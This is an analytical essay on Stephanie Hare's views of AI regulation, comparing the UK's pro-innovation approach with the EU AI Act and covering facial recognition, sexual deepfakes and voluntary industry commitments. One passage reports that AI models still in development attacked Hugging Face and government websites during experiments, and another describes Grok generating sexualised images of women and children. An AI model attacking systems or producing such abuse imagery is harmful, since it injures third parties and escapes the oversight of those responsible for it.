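# Stephanie Hare on AI Regulation: The UK's Pro-Innovation Approach and the EU AI Act

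## Stephanie Hare and the two approaches to regulating AI

Stephanie Hare is a US-born researcher, broadcaster and author based in London who comments publicly on how governments should control technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). The two jurisdictions closest to her work have taken different approaches. In March 2023 the UK government decided against a new AI law and asked existing regulators to apply shared principles, a policy it called the "pro-innovation approach". In 2024 the European Union passed the EU AI Act, a binding law in which duties depend mainly on how risky a use of AI is. Hare's arguments about what to regulate, how far to trust companies' promises and who should be held responsible for harm are relevant to both approaches, though she made most of them before either took its present form.

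Hare trained as a historian and wrote her doctorate at the London School of Economics on a French civil servant who helped deport people to Auschwitz, later became a government minister, and stood trial for crimes against humanity only at the end of his life. She interviewed him on and off for about three years. She told Tarran (2023), in *‘I’m way more into prevention than cure’*, that the case still shapes her thinking, and that engineers, too, often explain themselves by saying they did what the boss or the design specification required. Alongside her research, she worked for the consultancy Accenture, the data-analysis company Palantir and the political risk firm Oxford Analytica, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Dr Stephanie Hare*. She said in Oversharing's *Stephanie Hare on the 'wicked problem' of technology ethics* (2022) that ethics never came up at any of the companies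 that employed her. She went independent around 2018, partly because confidentiality agreements stop employees from discussing what they see. She now co-presents "AI Decoded", a weekly BBC television programme.

Hare's book, *Technology Is Not Neutral: A Short Guide to Technology Ethics*, came out in February 2022. Its guiding question, according to Breslin and Breslin's *Stephanie Hare* (2023), is how people can make and use technology in ways that "maximise benefits and minimise harms". Hare argues that those who design, fund and sell a technology share responsibility for the harm it does, because their choices affect other people. People who call technology neutral usually blame only whoever misuses it. One of her two long case studies is facial recognition in policing. The software has a poor record of misidentifying people with darker skin, and in the United States such errors have led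 to several wrongful arrests, which can happen even when police use the system as intended.

In an April 2022 review, Taylor, a digital sociology student and former digital ethics consultant, called the book an accessible introduction but criticised its argument about neutrality. Hare treats a hermit crab's use of another animal's shell as neutral, because the crab acts on genetic coding and cannot be responsible for it. Taylor objected that this ties neutrality to intention, while automated decisions affect people regardless of intent. The objection seems right about the crab, but it barely weakens the facial recognition case, which doesn't depend on bad intent. Taylor also complained that Hare asks where society should draw the line on a technology but deliberately gives no answer, offering philosophical tools for thinking about it instead. This complaint matters more for regulation, because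 legislators have to draw the line somewhere.

### The white paper

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* is a white paper (a formal statement of policy) that the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented to Parliament on 29 March 2023. It describes AI systems as adaptive, because they learn patterns from data and can make inferences their programmers did not foresee, and autonomous, because some can act without a person's continuing control. Ministers declined to assign risk levels to whole technologies or sectors. For example, they said a chatbot that handles returns for a clothing shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot that helps with medical diagnosis.

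Five principles were to guide regulators in judging each use:

- Safety, security and robustness: systems should work reliably, and the people responsible should keep checking for risks throughout a system's life.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to learn when and why an organisation uses AI, and to understand its decisions to a degree that fits the risk.
- Fairness: systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
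- Accountability and governance: there should be clear lines of responsibility along the supply chain.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able, where appropriate, to challenge a harmful outcome.

The principles had no statutory force. Existing regulators would interpret them and issue guidance, using powers they already held. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants, for instance, already answers to the Financial Conduct Authority for its treatment of customers and to the Information Commissioner's Office for its use of personal data, and it must obey equality law. The principles would guide how those regulators apply the rules. A team inside government would monitor risks and look for gaps, but there would be no new AI regulator.

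Ministers argued against legislating because rigid requirements could hold back innovation and slow the government's response to changes in the technology. They also said that sector regulators knew their own fields best, and that a new cross-sector body would bring "complexity and confusion". The UK government wanted regulators to consider the risks of failing to use AI as well, since a hospital that goes without a useful system may also harm patients. They expected eventually to place a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, but said they would drop the idea if the voluntary arrangement worked.

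The white paper acknowledged companies' complaints that the existing patchwork of law created uncertainty. One of its case studies, on automated medical triage, suggested that unclear liability could make it hard for a patient to obtain redress. Yet the approach created no new rights or routes to redress. The principles could make enforcement of existing law more consistent, but they gave an injured person nothing to enforce if that law did not cover the harm.

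### The UK position in December 2026

In February 2024, the UK government kept the framework in its response to the consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). It asked several regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April and announced £10 million to build up regulators' technical skills. It also accepted that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country", once governments understood the risks better. Such legislation would probably apply to the few companies developing highly capable general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. These models fit poorly into a system that divides responsibility by context of use. The government made a case for future binding requirements on their developers but set no date for introducing them.

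No general AI law has followed. A private member's bill to create a central AI authority lapsed at the 2024 general election and returned to the House of Lords on 4 March 2025, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which sets out the government's legislative programme, announced 37 bills but no plans to regulate AI further, as Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) noted.

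Ministers sent mixed signals about AI regulation in autumn 2026. On 23 September, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister in Andy Burnham's Labour government, wrote to a parliamentary committee in reply to a question that the "full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration (Narayan, 2026). *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that around the same time he told an audience at the Labour Party conference that there was no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law and a shortage of computing capacity already amounted to a ban on building superintelligence in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese interviewed, called this an overstatement, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit, which is different from a prohibition. Buyers said that apart from sector rules and general emergency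 powers, the UK had "nothing framed specifically at frontier models", the most advanced systems.

The tone was firmer on 12 October, when Narayan (2026) said in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Narayan also pointed to a ban on using AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament the same day, Narayan (2026) added that government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. Later that month, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a new government clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Such a clause would give ministers significant legal power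 over developers but would fall well short of a general AI law. The bill summary in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), dated 30 November, covers cyber security duties for essential services and data centres but does not mention the clause.

Burnham used that announcement to warn that AI able to improve itself without human direction was bringing the world to "a dangerous tipping point". The proposed remedy was a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on AI safety that the UK would pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. On 2 December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) confirmed that global standards would come first and any dedicated domestic law afterwards. Four days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further, saying it was "not as easy" as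 passing a law and seeing the risks disappear, as Corbett (2026) reported in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) reported that, in the same BBC interview, Reynolds also opposed a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release, arguing that Britain might lose access to those models if it regulated them. The Labour MP Liam Byrne countered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

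Ministers still decline to pass a general AI law, but their main reason has changed. In 2023 and 2024 they argued that it was too early to legislate because no one yet understood the risks well enough. By December 2026 the prime minister was describing those risks as urgent, and the argument against acting alone was that Britain had a weak bargaining position with foreign developers.

### The EU AI Act

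The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in all member states and also covers companies elsewhere that sell AI systems into the EU. It sorts systems into tiers, mostly by use. The top tier consists of practices that Article 5 forbids, including certain kinds of social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and inferring emotions at work or in schools except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

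Most of the Act concerns the next tier, high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or because it is used in a listed area: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration, and justice and elections. Some systems in those areas are exempt, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but never if they profile people. The tier below carries transparency duties. Chatbots must make clear that the user is dealing with a machine, and those who publish deepfakes must disclose them. Systems that fit none of these categories, such as spam filters, carry almost no duties.

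The Act divides high-risk duties between the "provider", roughly the developer, and the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system in its own work. For example, a software company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants is a provider. It must manage risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation, design the tool so that a person can oversee it, and assess whether it complies with the law before selling it. The employer who buys the tool is the deployer and must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it performs, keep its logs, and tell workers and applicants about it. Public bodies and some private ones, including lenders that score credit, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. An employer that puts its own name on the tool or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's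 duties. The Act sets out in advance the clear lines of responsibility that Britain seeks through its principle of accountability.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, whatever their eventual use. Developers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

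Fines for forbidden practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for most other breaches, including those by developers of general-purpose models, is €15 million or 3%. The maximum for giving authorities incorrect information is €7.5 million or 1%. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is generally the lower of the two figures.

The duties take effect in stages, and EU legislators have already moved some of the dates. In May 2026 they reached a provisional deal on an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, Osborne Clarke reported. The law entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the main high-risk duties would have begun, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). It postponed those duties and banned "nudification" apps, which generate fake nude images of real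 people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In December 2026, the European Commission announced the start of that ban in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes; the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models |
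| 2 December 2026 | The ban on nudification apps |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties in the listed areas (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

For now, the two regimes therefore differ less in practice than on paper. The company selling the tool for ranking applicants has no high-risk duties under the Act until December 2027. Until then, a rejected applicant in Paris, like one in London, depends largely on older law such as data protection and equality rules. The differences already in effect are the Act's bans, its transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes, and its rules for general-purpose models. British ministers argued in 2024 for binding law on the developers of such models, but no such law has passed.

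### What Hare has said, and when

Hare's views on regulation come mostly from interviews, most of them from 2023. The *Oversharing* conversation of 2022 covers her book and surveillance, and Philosophy News' undated *Interview With Stephanie Hare* covers the neutrality argument. In the interview with Tarran, published on 28 April 2023, she compares regulating AI with regulating forks. Breslin and Breslin followed in August. In September The Scotsman (2023) released a podcast in which she warned that the UK was heading towards a surveillance state. The Association of Nordic Engineers' *How can we hold tech accountable?* (2023), from October, covers the AI Act directly, but it is a summary with few of her own words. Carnegie Council's *Keeping Tech Ethics Grounded* came about two weeks after the UK's AI safety summit of November 2023 and includes a brief remark on British inaction. The latest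 is SuperDataScience's *Global Issues Accelerated by AI (with Solutions), feat. Stephanie Hare*, from October 2025, in which she called her book a "historical artifact" because it came out before generative AI became popular.

Hare was describing a draft of the AI Act when she told Tarran that it did not specifically cover ChatGPT and left "loopholes" on facial recognition. Negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models later that year. The white paper, then a month old, did not come up. Hare appears to have published no sustained commentary on the white paper's text, the Act's final division of duties between provider and deployer, or the Digital Omnibus. Readers can only infer her views on these from what she has said about regulation in general.

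## Whether to regulate the tool or its use

### The fork comparison

Hare's best-known comparison concerns whether the law should control a technology or what people do with it. She told Tarran in April 2023 that if one person stabs another with a fork, the law punishes the killing or injury, as it would with any other weapon, and has no special rules for forks. But some technologies do have their own rules, and Hare named biomedical technology, human genetics and "anything nuclear". She left open which group AI belongs to.

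The comparison came up again in October 2025, when the SuperDataScience host, Jon Krohn, asked Hare when it makes sense to regulate the tool. She started with aircraft, baby carriers and drugs, which must all meet safety standards before anyone relies on them. She then returned to the fork, which has many uses, nearly all of them harmless. She argued that the law should forbid stabbing people with forks and leave every other use alone. Hare concluded that prohibitions should be few, "like the 10 commandments", clear to everyone and easy to enforce. She also opposed requiring people to qualify before they can write code.

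Her answer contains both positions, because aircraft standards regulate a tool before anyone has misused it. Hare did not say what separates the aircraft from the fork. One plausible difference is that a fork can hurt only a few people, in ways anyone can see, while an aircraft can kill hundreds through a defect no passenger could detect. If so, the case for regulating a technology directly is stronger when the possible harm is larger and harder to foresee.

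Krohn objected that the UK does regulate knives. Hare agreed that Britain has had a knife problem, said she thinks about it a lot, and moved on. Under British law, shops may not sell most knives to children, and people may not carry most knives in public without a good reason. The law also bans some designs outright, such as "zombie" knives, which look like weapons from horror films, while kitchen knives remain legal. Lawmakers can therefore regulate who buys a tool, where people carry it or what it is designed for, so they have more options than Hare's comparison suggests.

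The fork comparison is also hard to reconcile with the argument of her book. In *Technology is Not Neutral*, a 2022 conference talk with the same title as the book, Hare quoted Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, on facial recognition. Vogels compared AI to steel mills, whose steel goes into both incubators and guns, and said society must decide which uses are acceptable. This is close to the reasoning behind the fork comparison, yet Hare counted Vogels among those she argues against. She said she had leaned towards their view herself in 2019, before her research changed her mind. The comparison and the book's argument are compatible only if a law about use can also bind the people who design and sell the tool.

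### The white paper and the AI Act by this test

Hare has not applied the comparison to the white paper or the final AI Act, and it fits each only partly. The white paper's starting point is the same as hers, since ministers refused to rate whole technologies and wanted regulators to judge each use in context. But "no stabbing" is a prohibition, and the white paper contains none. A bank cannot tell from the principle of fairness alone which ways of scoring loan applicants are illegal, and where clear rules exist, they come from older law.

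The AI Act also regulates mostly by use, and its list of forbidden practices is the closest thing in either regime to Hare's commandments. The high-risk tier is further from them because, although it starts from a use, such as ranking job applicants, it places most of the duties on the company that builds a tool for that use, before the sale, much as product safety law does for baby carriers. The Act is also hard to call simple, with 113 articles and 13 annexes. Verfassungsblog (2024) regretted that the final version added exceptions to the high-risk category that could let dangerous systems escape. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, argue that the law leaves critical regulatory tasks largely to AI providers without adequate oversight. If they are right, the Act does poorly on ease of enforcement.

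The rules for general-purpose models depart furthest from the fork comparison. Hare told Tarran that the Act did not really cover ChatGPT, which was broadly true of the draft. The European Commission wrote that draft in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and sorted systems by their intended purpose, which a general chatbot lacks. In late 2022, national governments proposed adding general-purpose AI but left the details for later. The final text added duties that apply to the model itself, however it is used. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call this a significant shift from reactive to proactive governance, though they question how enforceable and future-proof the Act is.

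In the same answer, Hare wondered whether good regulation should cover the technology at all, so her remark does not amount to a demand for such rules. In her next recorded comment on the Act, to Carnegie Council in November 2023, she said only that a vote was due in early December and that no comparable law was coming in the UK. The rules that emerged are much lighter than those for nuclear power. A developer must document a model and sometimes test it, but does not need a licence to release it.

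### Facial recognition

Hare has been clearer about biometrics, technology that identifies people by their faces, voices or other bodily features. She told Oversharing in 2022 that it belongs in the same category as AI weapons and genomic engineering. Since genetics was also one of her examples of a directly regulated technology, she seems to think facial recognition itself should be regulated, not just its use.

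One of her examples was Clearview AI, a US company that had reportedly collected more than 20 billion facial images, largely by copying them from the internet without people's consent. Several regulators ordered it to delete their residents' data. Hare thought this came too late, because the company had already used the images to build its tool. That is an argument for intervening before anyone uses the tool, as the AI Act does by banning untargeted scraping of faces. Hare also praised the biometric privacy law in her home state of Illinois, which civil liberties lawyers used against Clearview. But the Illinois law exempts government agencies, so it is little help with her main worry in London, the police.

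Hare accepted in the Tarran interview that police sometimes need to identify criminals and terrorists. But she asked whether society should become a "permanent dragnet" for that purpose, run by a force that she said had admitted to being institutionally racist, misogynist and homophobic. Louise Casey's official review of the Metropolitan Police made that finding in March 2023; the commissioner accepted the evidence but declined to use the word "institutional". Hare's argument doesn't depend on the admission, because she was objecting to giving a force with that record a technology that works less well on some skin colours.

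The police have since expanded their use of live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passing faces with a list of people the police are looking for. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, said that the technology had scanned more than 3 million people in London in a year. In June 2026, UnHerd (2026) reported that the force would install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho after a pilot in Croydon. The force had adopted the technology in 2016 and largely wrote its own rules.

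British police have relied on a patchwork of data protection and human rights law, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, and the Home Office has consulted on new legislation. In February 2026, Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, argued that the Met was using live facial recognition without clear legal authority (London Assembly, *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause*). Two months later, the High Court ruled that the Met's current use was lawful and proportionate, UnHerd reported. The ruling weakens Garbett's legal argument but leaves open Hare's question about how much surveillance the public should accept.

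The AI Act is stricter about live use. Police may use it to find suspects only in listed serious crimes. Every permitted use also requires a national law that allows it and approval from a court or independent authority. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. A London-style deployment that scans shoppers for a long and varied list of wanted people would probably fail these conditions. Gikay (2025), a legal scholar at Brunel University, warned that the rules will be hard to put into practice because no one has adequately tested the technology's accuracy or the legal boundaries.

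Hare complained in April 2023 that the draft had "so many loopholes", and campaigners were just as unhappy with the final text. EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024) called it "disappointingly full of holes". In Truthout's *EU's AI Act Falls Short*, the campaigner Ella Jakubowska said the law had taken steps to legalise live facial recognition across the EU. Her criticism seems too harsh, since police can use the technology under the Act only if their own country passes a law allowing it.

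The criticism is more convincing for retrospective searches, in which police compare a stored image with a database. Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’* reported in January 2024 that the German MEP Svenja Hahn objected to letting police do this without court approval. The final Act requires approval for some of these searches but exempts the initial identification of a suspect, when a false match can do most damage. Liberty Investigates describes such a case in Britain, in which officers arrested a man after software flagged him as a possible suspect. Thames Valley Police later acknowledged that bias in the technology may have led to the arrest. The force denied racial profiling on the grounds that officers had assessed the images themselves, so human review had not prevented the mistake. British police run more than 25,000 retrospective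 searches a month on the national database.

The other large gap is that the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law feared "a rights-free zone", according to Biometric Update's *Rights groups criticize EU AI Act for inadequate protections against potential abuse*. Hare had told Tarran that officials usually approve a system once someone cites national security, because nobody wants to have refused it before an attack. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so police who use the same system against ordinary crime must follow the Act. But outsiders will rarely be able to check how a security service uses its software.

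Facial recognition is therefore a difficult case for Hare's wish for clear rules. Anyone can recognise a stabbing, but a passer-by can't tell whether the police are using a camera to find a missing child or a protester. A complete ban would be easy to understand and enforce, but it would also rule out the uses that Hare accepts. *Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities of Live Facial Recognition Technology* rejects a ban and argues for adjusting the law step by step as evidence about the risks accumulates. That seems reasonable in principle, but the police in London had a decade to expand their use of the technology under rules that they largely set themselves.

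### Sexual deepfakes

In a Carnegie Council interview in November 2023, Hare answered a question about AI safety by raising the case of schoolgirls whose photographs had been turned into fake pornography. She said the girls and their parents had no protection and the police did not know whether it was a crime, because the technology had "completely eclipsed existing laws". She was talking about schools in several countries, but her claim was too strong for England and Wales, where the offence of making indecent images of children has covered realistic computer-made images as well as photographs since the 1990s. The law protected adult victims less, and it did little to restrict the apps used to make such images.

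Britain has since criminalised more of this conduct. Sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent became a specific offence in England and Wales in January 2024, and Space Daily reported in January 2026 that creating one was now a crime too. These laws fit the fork comparison closely because they forbid an act, whichever software the offender uses, and most people can understand them.

Enforcement is much harder, as the case of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, showed that winter. *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?* (Fedorczyk, 2026) describes how it produced sexualised images of women and children in response to simple requests. The University of Cape Town's *Harmscapes* puts the total at 1.8 million or more in nine days. Prosecutors could pursue only a tiny fraction of the users responsible, whereas the company could change the product for everyone at once. Fedorczyk argues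 that developers should build safeguards in from the start.

The EU's ban on nudification apps targets the product. An app whose purpose is to undress people is more like a zombie knife than a fork, and the public loses almost nothing if it is banned. Britain's Home Office said it was also legislating to ban nudification tools and that suppliers would face prison and substantial fines, according to the BBC's *Woman felt 'dehumanised'* from January 2026.

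Grok is closer to a kitchen knife, because most of what it can do is legal. Banning the chatbot would be excessive, while punishing only its users would leave it able to produce the images. A more practical rule would require the developer to block such images and would penalise it for failing to take reasonable precautions. British regulation of online platforms already contains a version of this idea. The regulator Ofcom said technology firms must "assess the risk" of users encountering illegal content, according to Dawn's *Grok AI being used to ‘digitally remove women’s clothing’*.

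### Models with countless uses

Grok also illustrates the main weakness of regulating by use. Lawmakers have to know which uses to forbid, but a general-purpose model has too many uses to list. The same model may summarise medical notes, write software and help a criminal break into a network, and people will find further uses after its release. Thousands of businesses may also build products on it. If the model has a dangerous flaw, rules on each product would make all these businesses deal with a problem only the developer can fix.

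Recent accidents reveal a more basic problem with the fork comparison, which assumes that someone is using the tool. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes badly designed experiments that summer in which AI companies' models attacked the AI firm Hugging Face and government websites in Australia and the US. The models were still in development, so no customer had misused them and no safeguard on a commercial product could have helped. The AI Act has a similar gap, since it largely excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market.

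A defender of use-based regulation can reply that running an experiment is also a use. The law could forbid companies from testing a model with hacking skills on a computer connected to the open internet, just as it restricts what laboratories do with dangerous viruses. Such a rule would govern conduct and could be as clear as Hare wants. It might also stay effective longer than a technical threshold. The AI Act identifies the riskiest models partly by the amount of computation used in training, and developers may learn to build equally dangerous models with less.

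This is a good reply, but it gives up much of the original distinction, because rules on how companies train and test a model are rules about making the tool. Use-based regulation still makes sense for most AI, including the clothing shop's chatbot and the software that ranks job applicants. It is much less convincing for the few models that can cause serious damage before anyone outside the company has used them. In April 2023, Hare told Tarran that she was skeptical of predictions that AI would destroy humanity and preferred to wait and see. The accidents of 2026 are a strong reason to put the most capable models in her nuclear and genetics group, though they do not prove those predictions right.

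## Whether voluntary commitments can replace law

### The "could I sue?" test

In November 2023 the UK hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. About two weeks later, Hare told Carnegie Council that the UK would introduce no regulation or legislation, and that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had been "very clear on that". Governments had instead promised more summits. Hare wanted them to keep talking, but she said it would all be "just a lot of talk" unless regulators gained the power to regulate, or consumers gained the power to file lawsuits and change how companies operate.

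Hare was just as doubtful about "guardrails", a word she mostly heard from people who did not want new regulation. She advised listeners to ask anyone who uses it what they mean. If they mean principles, guidelines or ethics committees, she said, "it does not work". She compared such measures to an umbrella in a hurricane, which is better than nothing but will not keep anyone dry. She judges a measure by whether it would let her sue someone, and whom she could hold liable.

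Hare did not apply this test to particular policies, but it is easy to do. The table covers three measures from 2023 and 2024 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that six American technology companies signed in September 2026.

| Measure | Can an injured person sue under it? | Can a regulator enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| White paper principles (2023) | No | Only where older law already covers the conduct |
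| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | No | No |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Not for compensation, though consumer organisations can bring some group actions | Yes |
| White House Accord (2026) | No | No |

The accord asks companies for four layers of checks on their work, with a role for outside evaluators and independent oversight from the board (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) pointed out. But US regulators can pursue deceptive business practices, so a company that advertises outside audits and then skips them might have to answer in court for misleading its customers.

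The AI Act's result is more surprising because the Act is by far the toughest of the four. It lets people complain to an authority and ask for an explanation of some high-risk decisions, but they must rely on other laws for compensation. This suggests that the test is too narrow even by Hare's own standards, since she would also accept regulators with real power, which the Act clearly provides.

The white paper is harder to judge, because Hare does not insist on a new AI law. She told Carnegie Council that governments could instead enforce existing consumer, competition and data protection law more strongly. Earlier that year she had told Tarran that governments might have "a lot more in our arsenal" than they were using. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission thought it could pursue companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. The pro-innovation approach rests on the same idea,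 so its success depends heavily on whether British regulators have the means to carry it out. One witness told a UK parliamentary committee that regulators lacked the resources and powers to deal with AI, and that those responsible for education had no explicit remit over technology in schools.

### British policy since the summit

Hare's prediction was about Sunak's government, but it has also held for the Labour governments that followed. In April 2025 the science minister, Lord Vallance, indicated that consultation on AI legislation would begin later that year, according to the law firm RPC. In July he told the House of Lords that ministers were "now looking at an AI Bill that would go across [sectors]" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). When a peer asked about legislation a year later, the government pointed instead to a "regulation for growth" bill and to its AI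 Security Institute, which tests advanced models (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Taken literally, Hare's prediction was too sweeping, since Parliament has passed narrower laws on sexual deepfakes.

Her later comments on UK policy are mostly about infrastructure. In October 2025, SuperDataScience asked Hare about the government's plans for AI growth. She said the electricity grid was "not fit for purpose" and wondered where the new data centres would go, what would power them and whether there would be enough water. She suggested counting in five to ten years how many had been built, and did not mention the missing AI bill.

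### Whether regulation holds back innovation

Governments that prefer voluntary measures usually argue, as the UK government did in its white paper, that law can slow innovation. Hare is suspicious of this argument when companies make it. She told Tarran that companies always warn lawmakers about slowing innovation and, if they get desperate, say that China will win.

Hare also thinks the argument is wrong. In the SuperDataScience interview, she said that safety standards like those for aircraft, baby carriers and drugs are a guarantee and a way to hold someone accountable when a product falls short. She added that "nobody's saying" such standards hinder innovation.

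Economists have argued for half a century that drug regulation can hold back innovation. In 1973 Sam Peltzman estimated that a 1962 US law, which made companies prove that their drugs worked, had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market. Critics replied that the number was also falling in countries without such a law. Whoever is right, few people would give up drug testing. Hare's examples are better evidence that the benefits of safety rules can outweigh their drawbacks than that the rules have no drawbacks.

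Hare also replied, according to the Association of Nordic Engineers, that regulation helps companies innovate because it makes clear what is allowed. She cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms.

Research on the GDPR is less encouraging. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. Its market model suggested that in the long run the GDPR would reduce the benefit users get from apps by about a third. Many of the apps that left had few users, so the fall in new apps matters more. But the law applied to the whole European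 market at once, so its effect is hard to separate from other changes in the store.

The GDPR may also have helped the largest companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for EU visitors. They tended to keep the biggest ones, including Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of this effect faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising.

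The GDPR also brought less clarity than Hare suggests. *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Meyers, 2025) points out that authorities in different member states, and sometimes within one, have interpreted it differently. Meyers worries that the AI Act will repeat the problem, because many national bodies will enforce it and even some basic definitions are unclear. Technology companies have occasionally delayed AI features in Europe, at least partly because of the Act. But Meyers thinks other factors have held back Europe's economy much more than regulation has.

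Having no law also creates uncertainty. RPC reported that Viscount Camrose, an AI minister under Sunak, told the Lords in April 2025 that uncertainty was "a real challenge" for everyone affected by AI. Lord Holmes, the Conservative peer behind the private member's bill, called the choice between innovation and regulation "complete nonsense" (Hogg, 2025, *‘Complete nonsense’ to choose between AI innovation and regulation*). His bill would write principles much like the white paper's into law. *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) cites research in which 89% of the public supported an independent regulator.

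Hare is right to distrust companies' warnings, which are self-interested. But the app study is a good reason to think a broad law can discourage new products, particularly from small firms that can't afford lawyers. The burden of an AI law would depend heavily on which companies it covered. A law limited to the few developers of the most capable models would not apply to most small firms.

### What voluntary commitments have achieved

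Voluntary measures can be adopted faster than laws. In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, seven leading AI companies made safety commitments at the White House, and others joined later. The AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to law, and its main duties for high-risk systems are still a year away. Governments can also revise a voluntary agreement quickly when the technology changes, and companies may be more open with an organisation that cannot fine them.

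Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the best example. It has become a respected centre for testing AI even though it has no legal right to see companies' models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls the institute's work "invaluable" and says voluntary cooperation made it possible. But the committee warned that cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that anyone will act if the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. Companies are most tempted to stop cooperating in these situations.

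The MPs' recommendations included a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. They used the word "guardrails" in their title while asking for new law, which is a small exception to Hare's rule about the word.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments from 2023, using only the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, since it may have good security and say little about it, but it does mean that the public cannot tell.

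Competition makes such promises hard to keep. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Hare told Tarran that the pause was "unenforceable" and "clearly not going to happen", and noted that Elon Musk had signed the letter and then quickly announced a rival to OpenAI. She described the proposal as a moratorium on AI research, which was broader than what the signatories wanted, and didn't mention that they had asked governments to step in if companies refused. But no pause followed. Later in the interview, Hare noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had talked publicly about the danger of AI getting out of control, but she recognised that he would lose market share if he held back alone.

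An agreement among all the main competitors could ease that problem, which favours the White House Accord. The accord may also become stronger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", Basu reported, and Washington was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In December 2026, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. If they do, the accord will have produced results within about three months, faster than almost any law could.

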